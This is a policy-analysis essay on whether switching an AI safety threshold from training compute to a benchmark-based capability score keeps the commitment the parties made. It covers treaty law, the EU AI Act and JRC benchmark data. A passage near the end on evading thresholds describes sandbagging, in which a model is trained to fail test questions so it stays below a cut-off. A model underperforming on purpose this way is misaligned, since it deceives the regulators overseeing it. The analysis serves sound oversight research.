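# Whether changing the metric of an agreed AI threshold requires renegotiation

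## Thresholds, metrics and the ways an agreement can be changed

An AI safety threshold is a point on a scale at which duties begin for the developer of an AI model. Governments that have set such thresholds have mostly chosen training compute as the scale, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider takes on extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

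Regulators use compute as a proxy for what a finished model can do because compute is easier to measure. As algorithms improve, however, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. One response is to replace compute with a capability evaluation, which tests what a trained model can do and scores it by a stated procedure. Parties who make that switch will usually mean to keep the commitment as strict as it was. Negotiators on tariffs, airline liability, greenhouse gases and missiles faced the questions of whether that is possible and who has to agree to the change long before anyone proposed an AI treaty.

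### The parts of a threshold

A threshold consists of a metric (the quantity measured) and a level (the value at which the threshold is crossed). To have any effect, it also needs a measuring procedure and a consequence. The table shows these four parts for the EU's compute threshold and for an invented rule based on a capability evaluation.

| Part | Compute threshold | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
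| Metric | Training compute, in FLOP | Share of tasks solved on a named test of cyber-attack skills |
| Level | 10^25 | 50 per cent |
| Measuring procedure | Which operations count, and who adds them up | Which edition of the test, which prompts and tools, how many attempts, at what stage of the model's life |
| Consequence | Duties to evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity | The same duties, if the drafters carry them over |

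The procedure for measuring compute can affect which models a threshold catches as much as the level does, though drafters tend to argue over the level. As Pistillo and colleagues explain, most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data. The EU's count is cumulative and also includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the final run and another 3 × 10^24 on synthetic data and fine-tuning, the model is below 10^25 on the narrow count and above it on the EU's. The metric and level have the same names in both cases, but the covered set, meaning all the models that the threshold catches, is different.

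The measurement procedure matters even more when the metric is an evaluation score. Pistillo and colleagues found no standard method: several benchmarks measure similar abilities, small changes in the wording of a prompt shift the score, and test questions sometimes leak into the training data. There is also no settled practice on whether to test a model before or after fine-tuning. A threshold of 50 per cent therefore means little until the parties have agreed on these details. The obligation that the threshold triggers may have to change too. A developer can estimate compute before training starts but can reliably learn a model's capabilities only afterwards, so a test score cannot trigger a duty to notify the regulator before training.

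### A change of unit and a change of metric

Some replacements are harmless. A mile is exactly 1.609344 kilometres, so a country that restates a speed limit of 60 miles per hour as 96.56 kilometres per hour changes nothing for drivers, apart from a tiny rounding difference. Writing 10^25 FLOP as 10 yottaFLOP would be equally harmless. If the country instead rounded the speed limit up to 100 kilometres per hour, it would raise the limit, and everyone could see by how much.

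Replacing engine size with top speed is different, because no formula converts litres into kilometres per hour. Cars with two-litre engines reach different top speeds because they differ in weight, gearing and shape. A government that taxed cars above two litres and now wants to tax fast cars "at the same level" has to decide what "the same level" means. It could use the top speed of the average two-litre car, or the speed that keeps the number of taxed cars the same. These give different figures, and under either of them some owners start paying while others stop.

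Under the old metric *m* with level *L*, the agreement covers every model *x* with *m(x)* ≥ *L*. If the new metric can be calculated from the old one by a rule *f* that always rises when *m* rises, the change is one of unit, and the level *f(L)* covers exactly the same models, including those not yet built. Where no such rule exists, a new level can still keep the covered set the same, but only if every covered model scores higher on the new metric than every uncovered one. If a covered model scores no higher than an uncovered one, any level low enough to include the first also includes the second. Even a level that keeps the covered set the same for today's models may not do so once new models are built.

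A proposal called effective compute shows how easily a change of metric can be mistaken for a change of unit. It would index the threshold to a base year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, so the law would refer to 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency". Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, a developer who trained a model eighteen months after the base date would reach the threshold with 2.5 × 10^24 actual operations, a quarter of the original number. The threshold would still be stated in FLOP, but there is no agreed way to calculate the efficiency gain, and any calculation depends on the chosen measure of performance. The conversion would therefore make the threshold depend partly on a capability test.

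Every replacement of a metric thus raises the factual question of whether the new metric, with its new level, keeps the commitment the parties made. If it does not, or if nobody can tell, the replacement also raises the legal question of whose consent it needs.

### Changing a treaty: interpretation

For agreements between states, the starting point is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out general rules for how states make, interpret and change treaties. Some states, including the United States, never ratified it, but they are still bound by much of its content because it largely restates customary law, as LegaCarta, a treaty database of the International Trade Centre, also describes it.

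The least demanding route is to interpret the existing text without amending it, which requires no ratification. Under Article 31, interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the treaty's terms, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 31(3) also requires the reader to take into account any later agreement between the parties on the treaty's meaning or application, any later practice in applying it that establishes their agreement on its meaning, and any relevant rules of international law that apply between them.

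The International Court of Justice has settled disputes over metrics by looking at how treaties were applied in practice. The founding convention of what is now the International Maritime Organization reserved seats on its Maritime Safety Committee for the "largest ship-owning nations", but didn't say whether to measure them by the tonnage on each country's register or the tonnage its nationals owned. In 1960 the court found that states had used registered tonnage when applying other articles of the convention, and concluded that the drafters were unlikely to have had any other criterion in mind. In an earlier case on customs duties in Morocco, the court found that officials had valued goods in several ways, and concluded that the treaty fixed no strict rule. The International Law Commission (2018), the UN body of jurists that drafted the Vienna Convention, discusses both cases in its conclusions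 on later agreements and practice.

In both cases the treaty had left the metric open. An AI treaty that imposed duties on "the most capable models" would also leave it open, and its parties could move from compute to test scores by agreeing on how to interpret that phrase. A treaty that named 10^25 floating-point operations would leave them far less room for reinterpretation, since no ordinary meaning of "operation" includes a test score.

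The agreement can take almost any form. According to the International Law Commission, it may appear in a non-binding memorandum of understanding, or in a decision of a conference of the parties if the decision expresses agreement in substance on what the treaty means. Not every party has to act, because silence can count as acceptance where the circumstances called for a reaction, though courts do not readily infer this. The parties must, however, have taken a position on the meaning of the text. Agreeing on a practical arrangement, or agreeing not to apply a clause for a while, does not amount to interpretation. The Commission gives the example of a 2011 memorandum between the United States and Mexico on cross-border trucking, which did not mention Canada, the third party to the North American Free Trade Agreement, and left existing treaty rights as they were. Similarly, two governments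 that tried out capability scores alongside an agreed compute threshold would probably not be interpreting their agreement or changing the rights under it.

### Changing a treaty: amendment, partial modification and adjustment

If the existing wording cannot be interpreted to cover the new metric, Article 39 of the Vienna Convention allows the parties to amend the treaty by agreement. The amending agreement need not have the same form as the original. For treaties with many parties, Article 40 sets a default procedure. Whoever proposes an amendment must notify all the contracting states, and each of them has the right to take part in the decision on the proposal and in the negotiation. The amendment binds only the states that join it.

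That last rule is awkward for thresholds because it can leave two in force at once. Suppose that A, B and C are parties to a treaty with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and that A and B accept an amendment replacing it with a test score but C does not. The test score then determines which models are subject to duties between A and B, while the compute threshold still applies between C and each of them. A developer in A would have to measure its models both ways, and a model that crosses only one threshold would be regulated under A's obligations to one treaty partner but not the other.

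Article 41 covers changes to a treaty that some of the parties make only among themselves from the outset. They may do this if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits such a change, they must not affect the other parties' rights or obligations, must not change any provision that the treaty's purpose depends on, and must tell the others what they plan. Two states could probably use this article to add a capability test alongside the compute threshold, because the other parties would lose nothing. Replacing the compute threshold is harder to defend, because the two states would stop applying the duties to models that were no longer covered. The other parties would then lose something they are owed under the treaty, and the threshold is likely to be a provision that the treaty's purpose depends on.

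These rules are defaults. Article 40 applies "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", and technical treaties often do provide otherwise. An adjustment clause lets a body, or a majority of the parties, change certain items without ratification, even if a minority objects. Under tacit acceptance, a proposed change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object before then. In both cases a state consents in advance, when it joins, which is attractive when the technology changes quickly.

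The answer then depends on what the clause covers. A power to "update the threshold" plainly covers lowering 10^25 FLOP to 10^24, but it is less clear whether it covers replacing FLOP with a score. A government that joined expecting experts to revise a number may feel that it never agreed to let them choose a different quantity, and the wording may not settle the matter. The parties would then have to return to Article 31 to interpret the clause.

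### Where interpretation stops

The boundary between interpreting a treaty and modifying it has been in dispute since the Vienna Convention was negotiated. Article 38 of the International Law Commission's original draft would have allowed the parties to modify a treaty through their later practice alone. The states at the Vienna conference deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many scholars concluded that the states had merely declined to address the point, and that customary law still permits such changes. International courts have mostly avoided saying that it does.

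Under Conclusion 7(3) of the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, parties who reach an agreement or follow a practice in applying a treaty are presumed to intend to interpret it, not to amend or modify it. The paragraph adds that the possibility of amending a treaty through practice "has not been generally recognized". The UN General Assembly welcomed the conclusions, which are not themselves binding law.

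International courts and tribunals differ on whether practice can modify a treaty. The International Court of Justice has remarked that a change of title to territory through conduct "cannot be wholly precluded as a possibility in law", but it has never expressly held that practice modified a treaty. Instead, it has read treaties very broadly, sometimes in ways that are hard to reconcile with the text. The European Court of Human Rights went further in 2010. Nearly all member states had signed a protocol against the death penalty, and the court treated this, together with their consistent practice, as a strong sign that they had amended the exception for capital punishment in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization refuses to accept any interpretation that would modify an obligation, and the organization's dispute rules support this position.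 The Commission says that the treaty itself governs the matter first. Where the treaty gives no guidance, the Commission concedes, quoting the treaty lawyer Ian Sinclair, that the line between interpretation and modification is sometimes "difficult, if not impossible, to fix".

The presumption can be argued both ways when the metric changes. Parties who call their new capability test a "clarification" of an old compute threshold have some advantage, because courts give them wide latitude, occasionally beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. They can also argue that compute was only ever a proxy, so a better measure serves the treaty's purpose. The opposing argument is that parties should not use informal means to avoid a treaty's amendment procedure, a consideration that the International Law Commission thinks has gained weight over time. This objection looks stronger where the text gives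 both a number and a unit and the new metric would change what the treaty covers. But if every party is content, none will bring a case, and the objection is more likely to come from a domestic legislature.

### Domestic approval and non-binding commitments

A state's international consent to a change is separate from the approval its government needs at home. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty in the constitutional sense, and presidents and senators have disagreed about whether a later change needs it again. Other countries have their own rules. An amendment will often have to go back to the legislature, while an agreed interpretation usually does not, so a government short of votes has good reason to describe a new metric as an interpretation of the existing text. Several states at the Vienna conference worried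 that governments could bypass their legislatures this way. The International Law Commission considers that concern more relevant now than it was then, citing among other things a 2001 judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court on NATO's Strategic Concept.

A government could bind its country to a new AI metric under international law while breaching its own constitution. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not rely on its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. Under Article 46, it can escape a commitment that its government made without proper authority only if the violation was manifest and concerned a domestic rule of fundamental importance.

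None of these rules applies to every AI commitment. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. That definition excludes company safety policies, contracts between companies, and voluntary texts such as the code of conduct for advanced AI developers that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023. Statutes such as the EU's AI Act have their own amendment procedures. Whoever wrote a voluntary commitment can usually replace its metric without asking anyone, unless a contract or a consumer-protection law prevents it.

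## Would a capability score catch the same AI models as a compute threshold?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, published a proposal by three outside experts for measuring those capabilities directly. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) combined 33 models' results on four benchmarks into one score and showed how a regulator could set a cut-off. Their table doesn't list training compute, but some developers have disclosed enough to estimate it, and among those models the score and the compute threshold select different sets.

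### How the score works

The four benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (general knowledge questions with ten possible answers each), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Each score is the share of tasks the model got right, from 0 to 1.

The experts combined them using principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives each benchmark's weight from the data. The analyst first subtracts the average result on each benchmark and divides by a measure of its spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results doesn't dominate. Each model is then a point with four coordinates, one per benchmark, and the method finds the straight line through the points along which the models differ most. This line is called the first principal component, and a model's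 position on it is its score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the line as general capability, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. It accounted for 69 per cent of the variation among the models, so almost a third of the differences between them disappear when four numbers become one. With the weights rounded, the formula is:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

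The constant at the end puts the average model at zero. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, got 0.732, 0.359, 0.452 and 0.829 on the four benchmarks, in that order. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got 0.763, 0.551, 0.662 and 0.884. Their scores are:

Llama 3.1 405B: 1.90 + 1.17 + 1.04 + 1.64 − 5.25 = 0.51 (to two decimal places, before rounding the terms)

DeepSeek-V3: 1.98 + 1.80 + 1.52 + 1.75 − 5.25 = 1.81 (likewise)

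With unrounded weights the published scores are 0.523 and 1.827.

The mathematics does not determine the cut-off, so the experts propose that the regulator choose a model it considers borderline and use that model's score. Their example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gives a cut-off of 0.99, which nine of the 33 models reach. They call this choice arbitrary and add that by July 2025 a more capable model, such as OpenAI's o1, would have been more realistic. The cut-off therefore depends on a judgement about one model, much as the 10^25 FLOP threshold depended on a judgement about which models were the most advanced when legislators drafted the Act.

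### The same models on both metrics

Training compute is easy to estimate if the developer publishes the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a companion study for the JRC, explains that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token. Two of these produce a prediction and four correct the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

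Meta's model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and only active parameters count toward training compute. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

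Two more models from the table fall between them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has about 73 billion parameters and up to 18 trillion training tokens, for at most 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, but its French developer, Mistral, has not published a token count. The model would cross 10^25 FLOP at 13.6 trillion tokens. The other three developers all used more than that, so Mistral Large 2 probably crossed the threshold, though this is a guess based on what competitors did.

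| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | How firm is the estimate? | Above 10^25? | Capability score | Reaches 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Firm | Yes | 0.523 | No |
| Mistral Large 2 (November 2024 version) | Perhaps just above 10^25 | Weak: no token count | Probably | 0.942 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Up to 7.9 × 10^24 | Fair: close to the threshold | Probably not | 1.108 | Yes |
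| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Firm | No | 1.827 | Yes |

Replacing the EU's threshold with this score would release Meta from the extra duties for Llama 3.1 405B and impose them on DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3. If the two less certain estimates are right, the change would also release Mistral from those duties and impose them on Alibaba, for one model each.

No cut-off on this score can reproduce the set of models that 10^25 FLOP covers. To include Llama 3.1 405B, the regulator would have to lower the cut-off to 0.523, which would raise the number of covered models from nine to 13 and still cover DeepSeek-V3. To exclude DeepSeek-V3, it would have to raise the cut-off above 1.827, which would leave only four models covered and exclude GPT-4o itself. The Llama and DeepSeek figures are enough to show that no cut-off works, without the two weaker estimates.

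Within one developer's model family, more compute generally produces a better model, so it would be wrong to conclude from four models that compute is unrelated to ability. The three Llama 3.1 models in the table, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, score −1.800, −0.023 and 0.523, and the larger Qwen2.5 model also scores higher than the smaller one. The relationship breaks down when developers use different data and methods, and a legal threshold has to apply to all developers.

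### How far the scores can be trusted

Two of the four benchmarks, GPQA-diamond and MATH, account for about 85 per cent of the gap between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The two models are close on general knowledge and programming. On HumanEval alone, with GPT-4o again as the reference, DeepSeek-V3 would fall below the line, at 0.884 against 0.902. Whoever selects the benchmarks therefore has considerable influence over which companies have duties.

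Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the choice of benchmarks. They removed one benchmark at a time and compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The values ranged from 0.913 to 0.932, which means that 18 to 23 of the 528 possible pairs among the 33 models swapped order. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the benchmark results reversed nine pairs. The researchers concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes, but they called this analysis preliminary.

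That conclusion holds for ranking models from strong to weak. A legal threshold must also reliably place each model above or below the line. Mistral Large 2 misses the cut-off by 0.05, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would put it over. The noise in the experts' test was larger than that. Models near the line can therefore change legal status from one run to the next, even when the ranking is almost perfectly stable.

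The data also contain plain failures. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of its token allowance before submitting an answer. Ranked by compute, it would have to be above DeepSeek-V3, since it needed additional training. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a higher MATH score (0.733) than OpenAI's o1-preview (0.730). The 0.733 figure must be an error or one of the missing entries that the team filled in statistically. Since the weights come from the whole table, bad rows can affect every model's score. The experts call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures and say a real system would have to be far more rigorous.

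The two metrics still don't match. A plain average of the four results, which needs no principal component analysis, puts the models in the same order: 0.59 for Llama 3.1 405B, 0.63 for Mistral Large 2, 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.65 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.72 for DeepSeek-V3. Better testing might well move Mistral or Qwen across the capability threshold, but DeepSeek-V3's average would have to fall much further, by 0.13, to reach Llama's.

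Compute estimates also contain errors. Erben and colleagues estimated training compute for 23 models in two ways, one using the formula above and the other using the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully they were used. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error of that size would be enough to push Qwen2.5-72B over 10^25 FLOP, but DeepSeek-V3's estimate would have to triple to exceed the threshold. A more detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25, so the model is over the threshold either way.

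Counting rules also differ in what they include. Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used for abandoned experiments and for generating synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although the EU's count includes synthetic data. They would include computation tied to the particular model in training, such as the games that a game-playing system plays against itself to learn. In DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, generating each move took several hundred times as much computation as learning from it. For such a system, the counting rule alone could determine whether it exceeds the threshold.

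### Why a conversion goes out of date

If the regulator officially equated 10^25 FLOP with a certain score, the conversion would at best be accurate on the day it was announced. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Reaching the same score would then take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two, about a ninth of the original amount.

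Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. The nine-month doubling that Pistillo and colleagues cite amounts to a factor of 2.5 a year, which would lower the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^24 after two years. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate that the compute required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. After two years, the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP would be 3 × 10^24 with a 14-month halving time and 3.6 × 10^23 with a five-month one. Two experts could therefore apply this research honestly and disagree about the current conversion by a factor of about eight.

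More research may not narrow the range quickly. Erben and colleagues point out that testing efficiency at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly. Improvements made after the main training run are a further complication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites research that equates such improvements with 5 to 20 times more training compute, while the fine-tuning usually costs around 1 per cent as much as the original run.

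Since then, developers have also found ways to get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try repeatedly. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. The hundredfold difference is illustrative, not measured. Still, any conversion between training compute and capability scores is difficult because one model can have several scores, depending on how much computation the tester allows per question, while its training compute stays the same.

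Drift also makes it unclear what keeping a threshold at the same level means. To keep covering a fixed level of ability, a regulator would have to lower the compute figure as algorithms improve, to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years in the example above. The Act's definition, however, refers to the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a target that moves with the frontier. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold that kept pace would rise from 10^25 to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, more than a hundred times the lowered figure. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because the current one would cover too many older models. Either policy could be defended as preserving the original commitment, so the parties would have to settle which one they meant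 before judging whether a new metric preserves it.

The capability score would also have to change. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months, partly because benchmarks saturate. This means that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 95 per cent on MATH and 97 per cent on HumanEval, and the experts thought HumanEval had probably stopped distinguishing leading models by May of that year. A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a score of 4.90, which no model can exceed however capable it is, whereas FLOP has no maximum.

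A regulator who replaced a saturated benchmark would be changing the metric again, with new weights and a new cut-off. Parties who agree to move from compute to a capability score are therefore unlikely to change the metric only once. Each new metric would still be called the capability score, and the parties would need to decide at the outset who may choose the next one.

### When the duty begins

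A developer's estimate of the compute it will need becomes more reliable as training approaches. Erben and colleagues divide the preparations into stages. Three to twelve months ahead, the developer plans its infrastructure and has only a rough idea of the model's size. In the last few weeks, it runs small experiments to predict how the full model will behave. It commits the resources between two weeks and a few days before training starts. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer notify the regulator at this last stage, because the estimate is reliable by then and most of the money is unspent.

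The main training run typically lasts another two to six months, so changing only the rule's metric to a capability score would delay the duty by at least that long. Some precautions lose much of their value if delayed. Heim and Koessler give the example of cybersecurity during training, which protects the model against theft. A rule that applied only after the test would not cover that period. Developers can try to forecast test results, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts still highly unreliable.

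Early notice also has limits, because before training there is no model to examine and the developer can supply information mostly about hardware and plans. Erben and colleagues therefore propose a first notification before training and fuller ones once training is complete and the model is final. A capability score would fit in the later notifications.

### Who can check the result

Much of the evidence about compute is held outside the developer's organisation. Cloud companies bill for chips, so they know how many a customer used and for how long, and a regulator can use those records without seeing the model's design or data. The regulator can also compare the developer's two estimates and ask questions if they differ widely. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could falsify both estimates so that they agree. They also note that some developers and cloud companies belong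 to the same group, and that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, where EU inspectors cannot easily reach them.

Compute is less well verified in practice than its supporters sometimes imply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU and American rules both relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Ansari rates using cloud billing records as feasible now, although they don't cover a company's own data centres. Chips that count their own operations in a way an inspector could trust still need research. One estimate he cites is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

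To check a capability score, an inspector has to use the model. Running the tests need not be expensive. Hobbhahn and colleagues would generally exclude a benchmark that costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one engineer more than three days to set up. Access is harder, because the inspector must be able to question the model, know which tools and settings the developer used, and have some assurance that the tested model is the one the public will get. Between rival states, that would mean opening an unreleased model to the other side's experts, which is far more intrusive than exchanging electricity or chip records.

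The regulator must also decide whether to keep any test questions secret. If it publishes them all, developers can assess their own models, but the questions may end up in the training data and inflate the results. If it keeps some hidden, the results are more trustworthy, but a developer near the cut-off can't know its legal position until the regulator has run the test. The experts mention both options and leave the choice to the regulator. A FLOP count avoids this problem because developers can know exactly how the regulator will count without that knowledge distorting the result.

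### How developers could avoid each threshold

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by using less compute, but this usually produces a weaker model, which is part of what the threshold is meant to achieve. Heim and Koessler regard this as one of the main advantages of compute as a metric. Developers can avoid the threshold more effectively by exploiting what the rules don't count. They might split a training run among several cloud providers so that none sees the total, start from someone else's finished model, train on data generated by another large model, or train a smaller model and give it more computation when it answers. The last method needs no additional training compute, and Ansari notes that neither the EU threshold nor the former American one addressed it.

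A developer facing a capability threshold has an incentive to make its model look less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. A small drop in one score may be enough. Under the formula, Qwen2.5-72B would fall below the cut-off if its score on GPQA-diamond fell from 44.9 to 41.4 per cent. GPQA-diamond is the obvious target because it has the largest weight per percentage point. A developer could train the model to fail certain questions, or test it with poor tools or too few tokens. The DeepSeek-R1 result shows that bad testing can also hide a strong model's capability unintentionally.

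Hobbhahn and colleagues propose banning developers from training on the test questions and using statistical checks and whistleblowers to help expose those who do. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the same method, its result would prevail. They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers avoid models with poor scores. That argument works best for companies that use published benchmarks to sell their models, and less well for models that a company or government keeps for its own use. A treaty partner might worry most about models of the second kind.

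Regulators can also use the two metrics to check each other. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, since the developer may have under-reported it. That test would draw attention to DeepSeek-V3, though efficient training could explain its result just as well as a false declaration. Regulators can use the check to choose which models to investigate, but drift limits its value as proof of under-reporting.

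### Keeping compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use both metrics, one after the other. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold would have to notify the regulator, evaluate the model and take a few precautions. The evaluation results would then determine which lasting safety measures the model needs. They argue that a crude metric should trigger light duties that the regulator can lift again, while heavier duties should depend on a more accurate metric. Compute is crude, but a regulator can apply it early and to everyone. If Llama 3.1 405B turned out to be less capable than its training compute suggested, Meta would still have to notify the regulator and test the model, but could then drop the precautions that proved unnecessary.

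This two-stage approach is a good answer to the complaint that compute covers models that pose little danger. It does less about the opposite problem, that compute misses models that do pose danger. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't pass the compute filter, so it is never evaluated. Erben and colleagues reply that the AI Act separately lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. That helps only if the Commission learns about the model in some other way. Lowering the filter to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would bring in DeepSeek-V3, but also a large number of other models. Even at 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues' projections for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

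The case for replacing compute altogether rests on those missed models. If the rule is meant to address what models can do, it is hard to defend a threshold that exempts the more capable of two models because it was trained with less compute, and it gets harder as algorithms improve. A capability score comes closer to measuring what legislators cared about. But the JRC benchmarks test general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and a model's danger also depends on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. A regulator who switched would get a better proxy but lose advance notice and simpler verification. That seems a poor exchange for a first trigger at present, and Hobbhahn and colleagues do not say whether their score is suitable for classifying models as a systemic risk.

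The parties' obligations also depend on how the drafters combine the two metrics. If the full duties apply only to models that cross both thresholds, the rule can remove models from the set covered by the compute threshold but cannot add any. Of the two models with firm estimates, Llama 3.1 405B would drop out and DeepSeek-V3 would stay out. If crossing either threshold is enough, the rule can only add models, and both would be covered. Replacing the compute threshold with the capability score would remove Llama 3.1 405B and add DeepSeek-V3. A government that cares most about keeping existing protection could accept the "either" rule because no covered model would drop out, but a government whose companies build efficient models would take on new obligations. Both would have grounds to object to replacement, the first because it removes a covered model and the second because it still adds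 obligations.

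## Who may change the threshold in the EU AI Act and in California law

EU legislators gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to change the figure of 10^25 FLOP without reopening the AI Act. It is less clear whether the Commission could also replace compute with a capability score. That depends on the figure's role in the Act.

### How a model comes to have systemic risk

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in that category if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as indicators and benchmarks. This test contains no number, and the figure of 10^25 FLOP in the article's next paragraph only creates a presumption. A model above that figure counts as having such capabilities until its provider shows otherwise.

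Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The provider may contest the classification at the same time. According to the Commission's published answers on the Act, it can do so with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Evidence of good safeguards will generally not be enough, because safeguards manage a risk without making the model less capable. The duties apply while the Commission considers the evidence, and they end for that model if the Commission agrees.

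The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, benchmark and evaluation results, reach in the EU market, and number of registered end users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission has considerable discretion. Under Article 52, a provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

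### A capability threshold with compute as its proxy

On this reading, the EU has had a capability threshold from the start and uses compute as a quick way to apply it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act supports this reading. It describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the Act entered into force, and 10^25 FLOP as an "initial threshold". Recitals explain the reasons for a law and are not themselves binding, but courts use them to interpret its articles. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide from its research service, also describes the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Meta could therefore try to take Llama 3.1 405B out of the category, and the Commission could try to bring DeepSeek-V3 in, without any amendment to the Act.

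Read literally, Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute its developer used. But the European Commission tells providers of models below 10^25 FLOP that it does not expect them to notify it or follow the safety and security rules unless it has designated their model. In practice, this makes compute the only automatic trigger. Compute also determines who has to make the case. Above the threshold, the provider must show that its model is not among the most capable, while below it the Commission must show that the model is equivalent to the most capable ones. If the Commission removed the compute threshold without replacing it with another presumption, it would have to make the case for every model.

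The capability test compares each model with the most advanced ones, so a provider may find it easier to contest a classification each year, even if the compute threshold never changes. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the comparison itself. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, and they worry about smaller systems built into critical infrastructure. A better metric would not resolve their objection, because they disagree with the definition that the metric is used to apply.

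### How far the power to amend reaches

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission amend or supplement part of a law without a new legislative vote. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows this only for "non-essential elements" and reserves the essential ones for the legislature. The Commission could clearly use this power to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, but it is less clear whether it could replace FLOP with a benchmark score.

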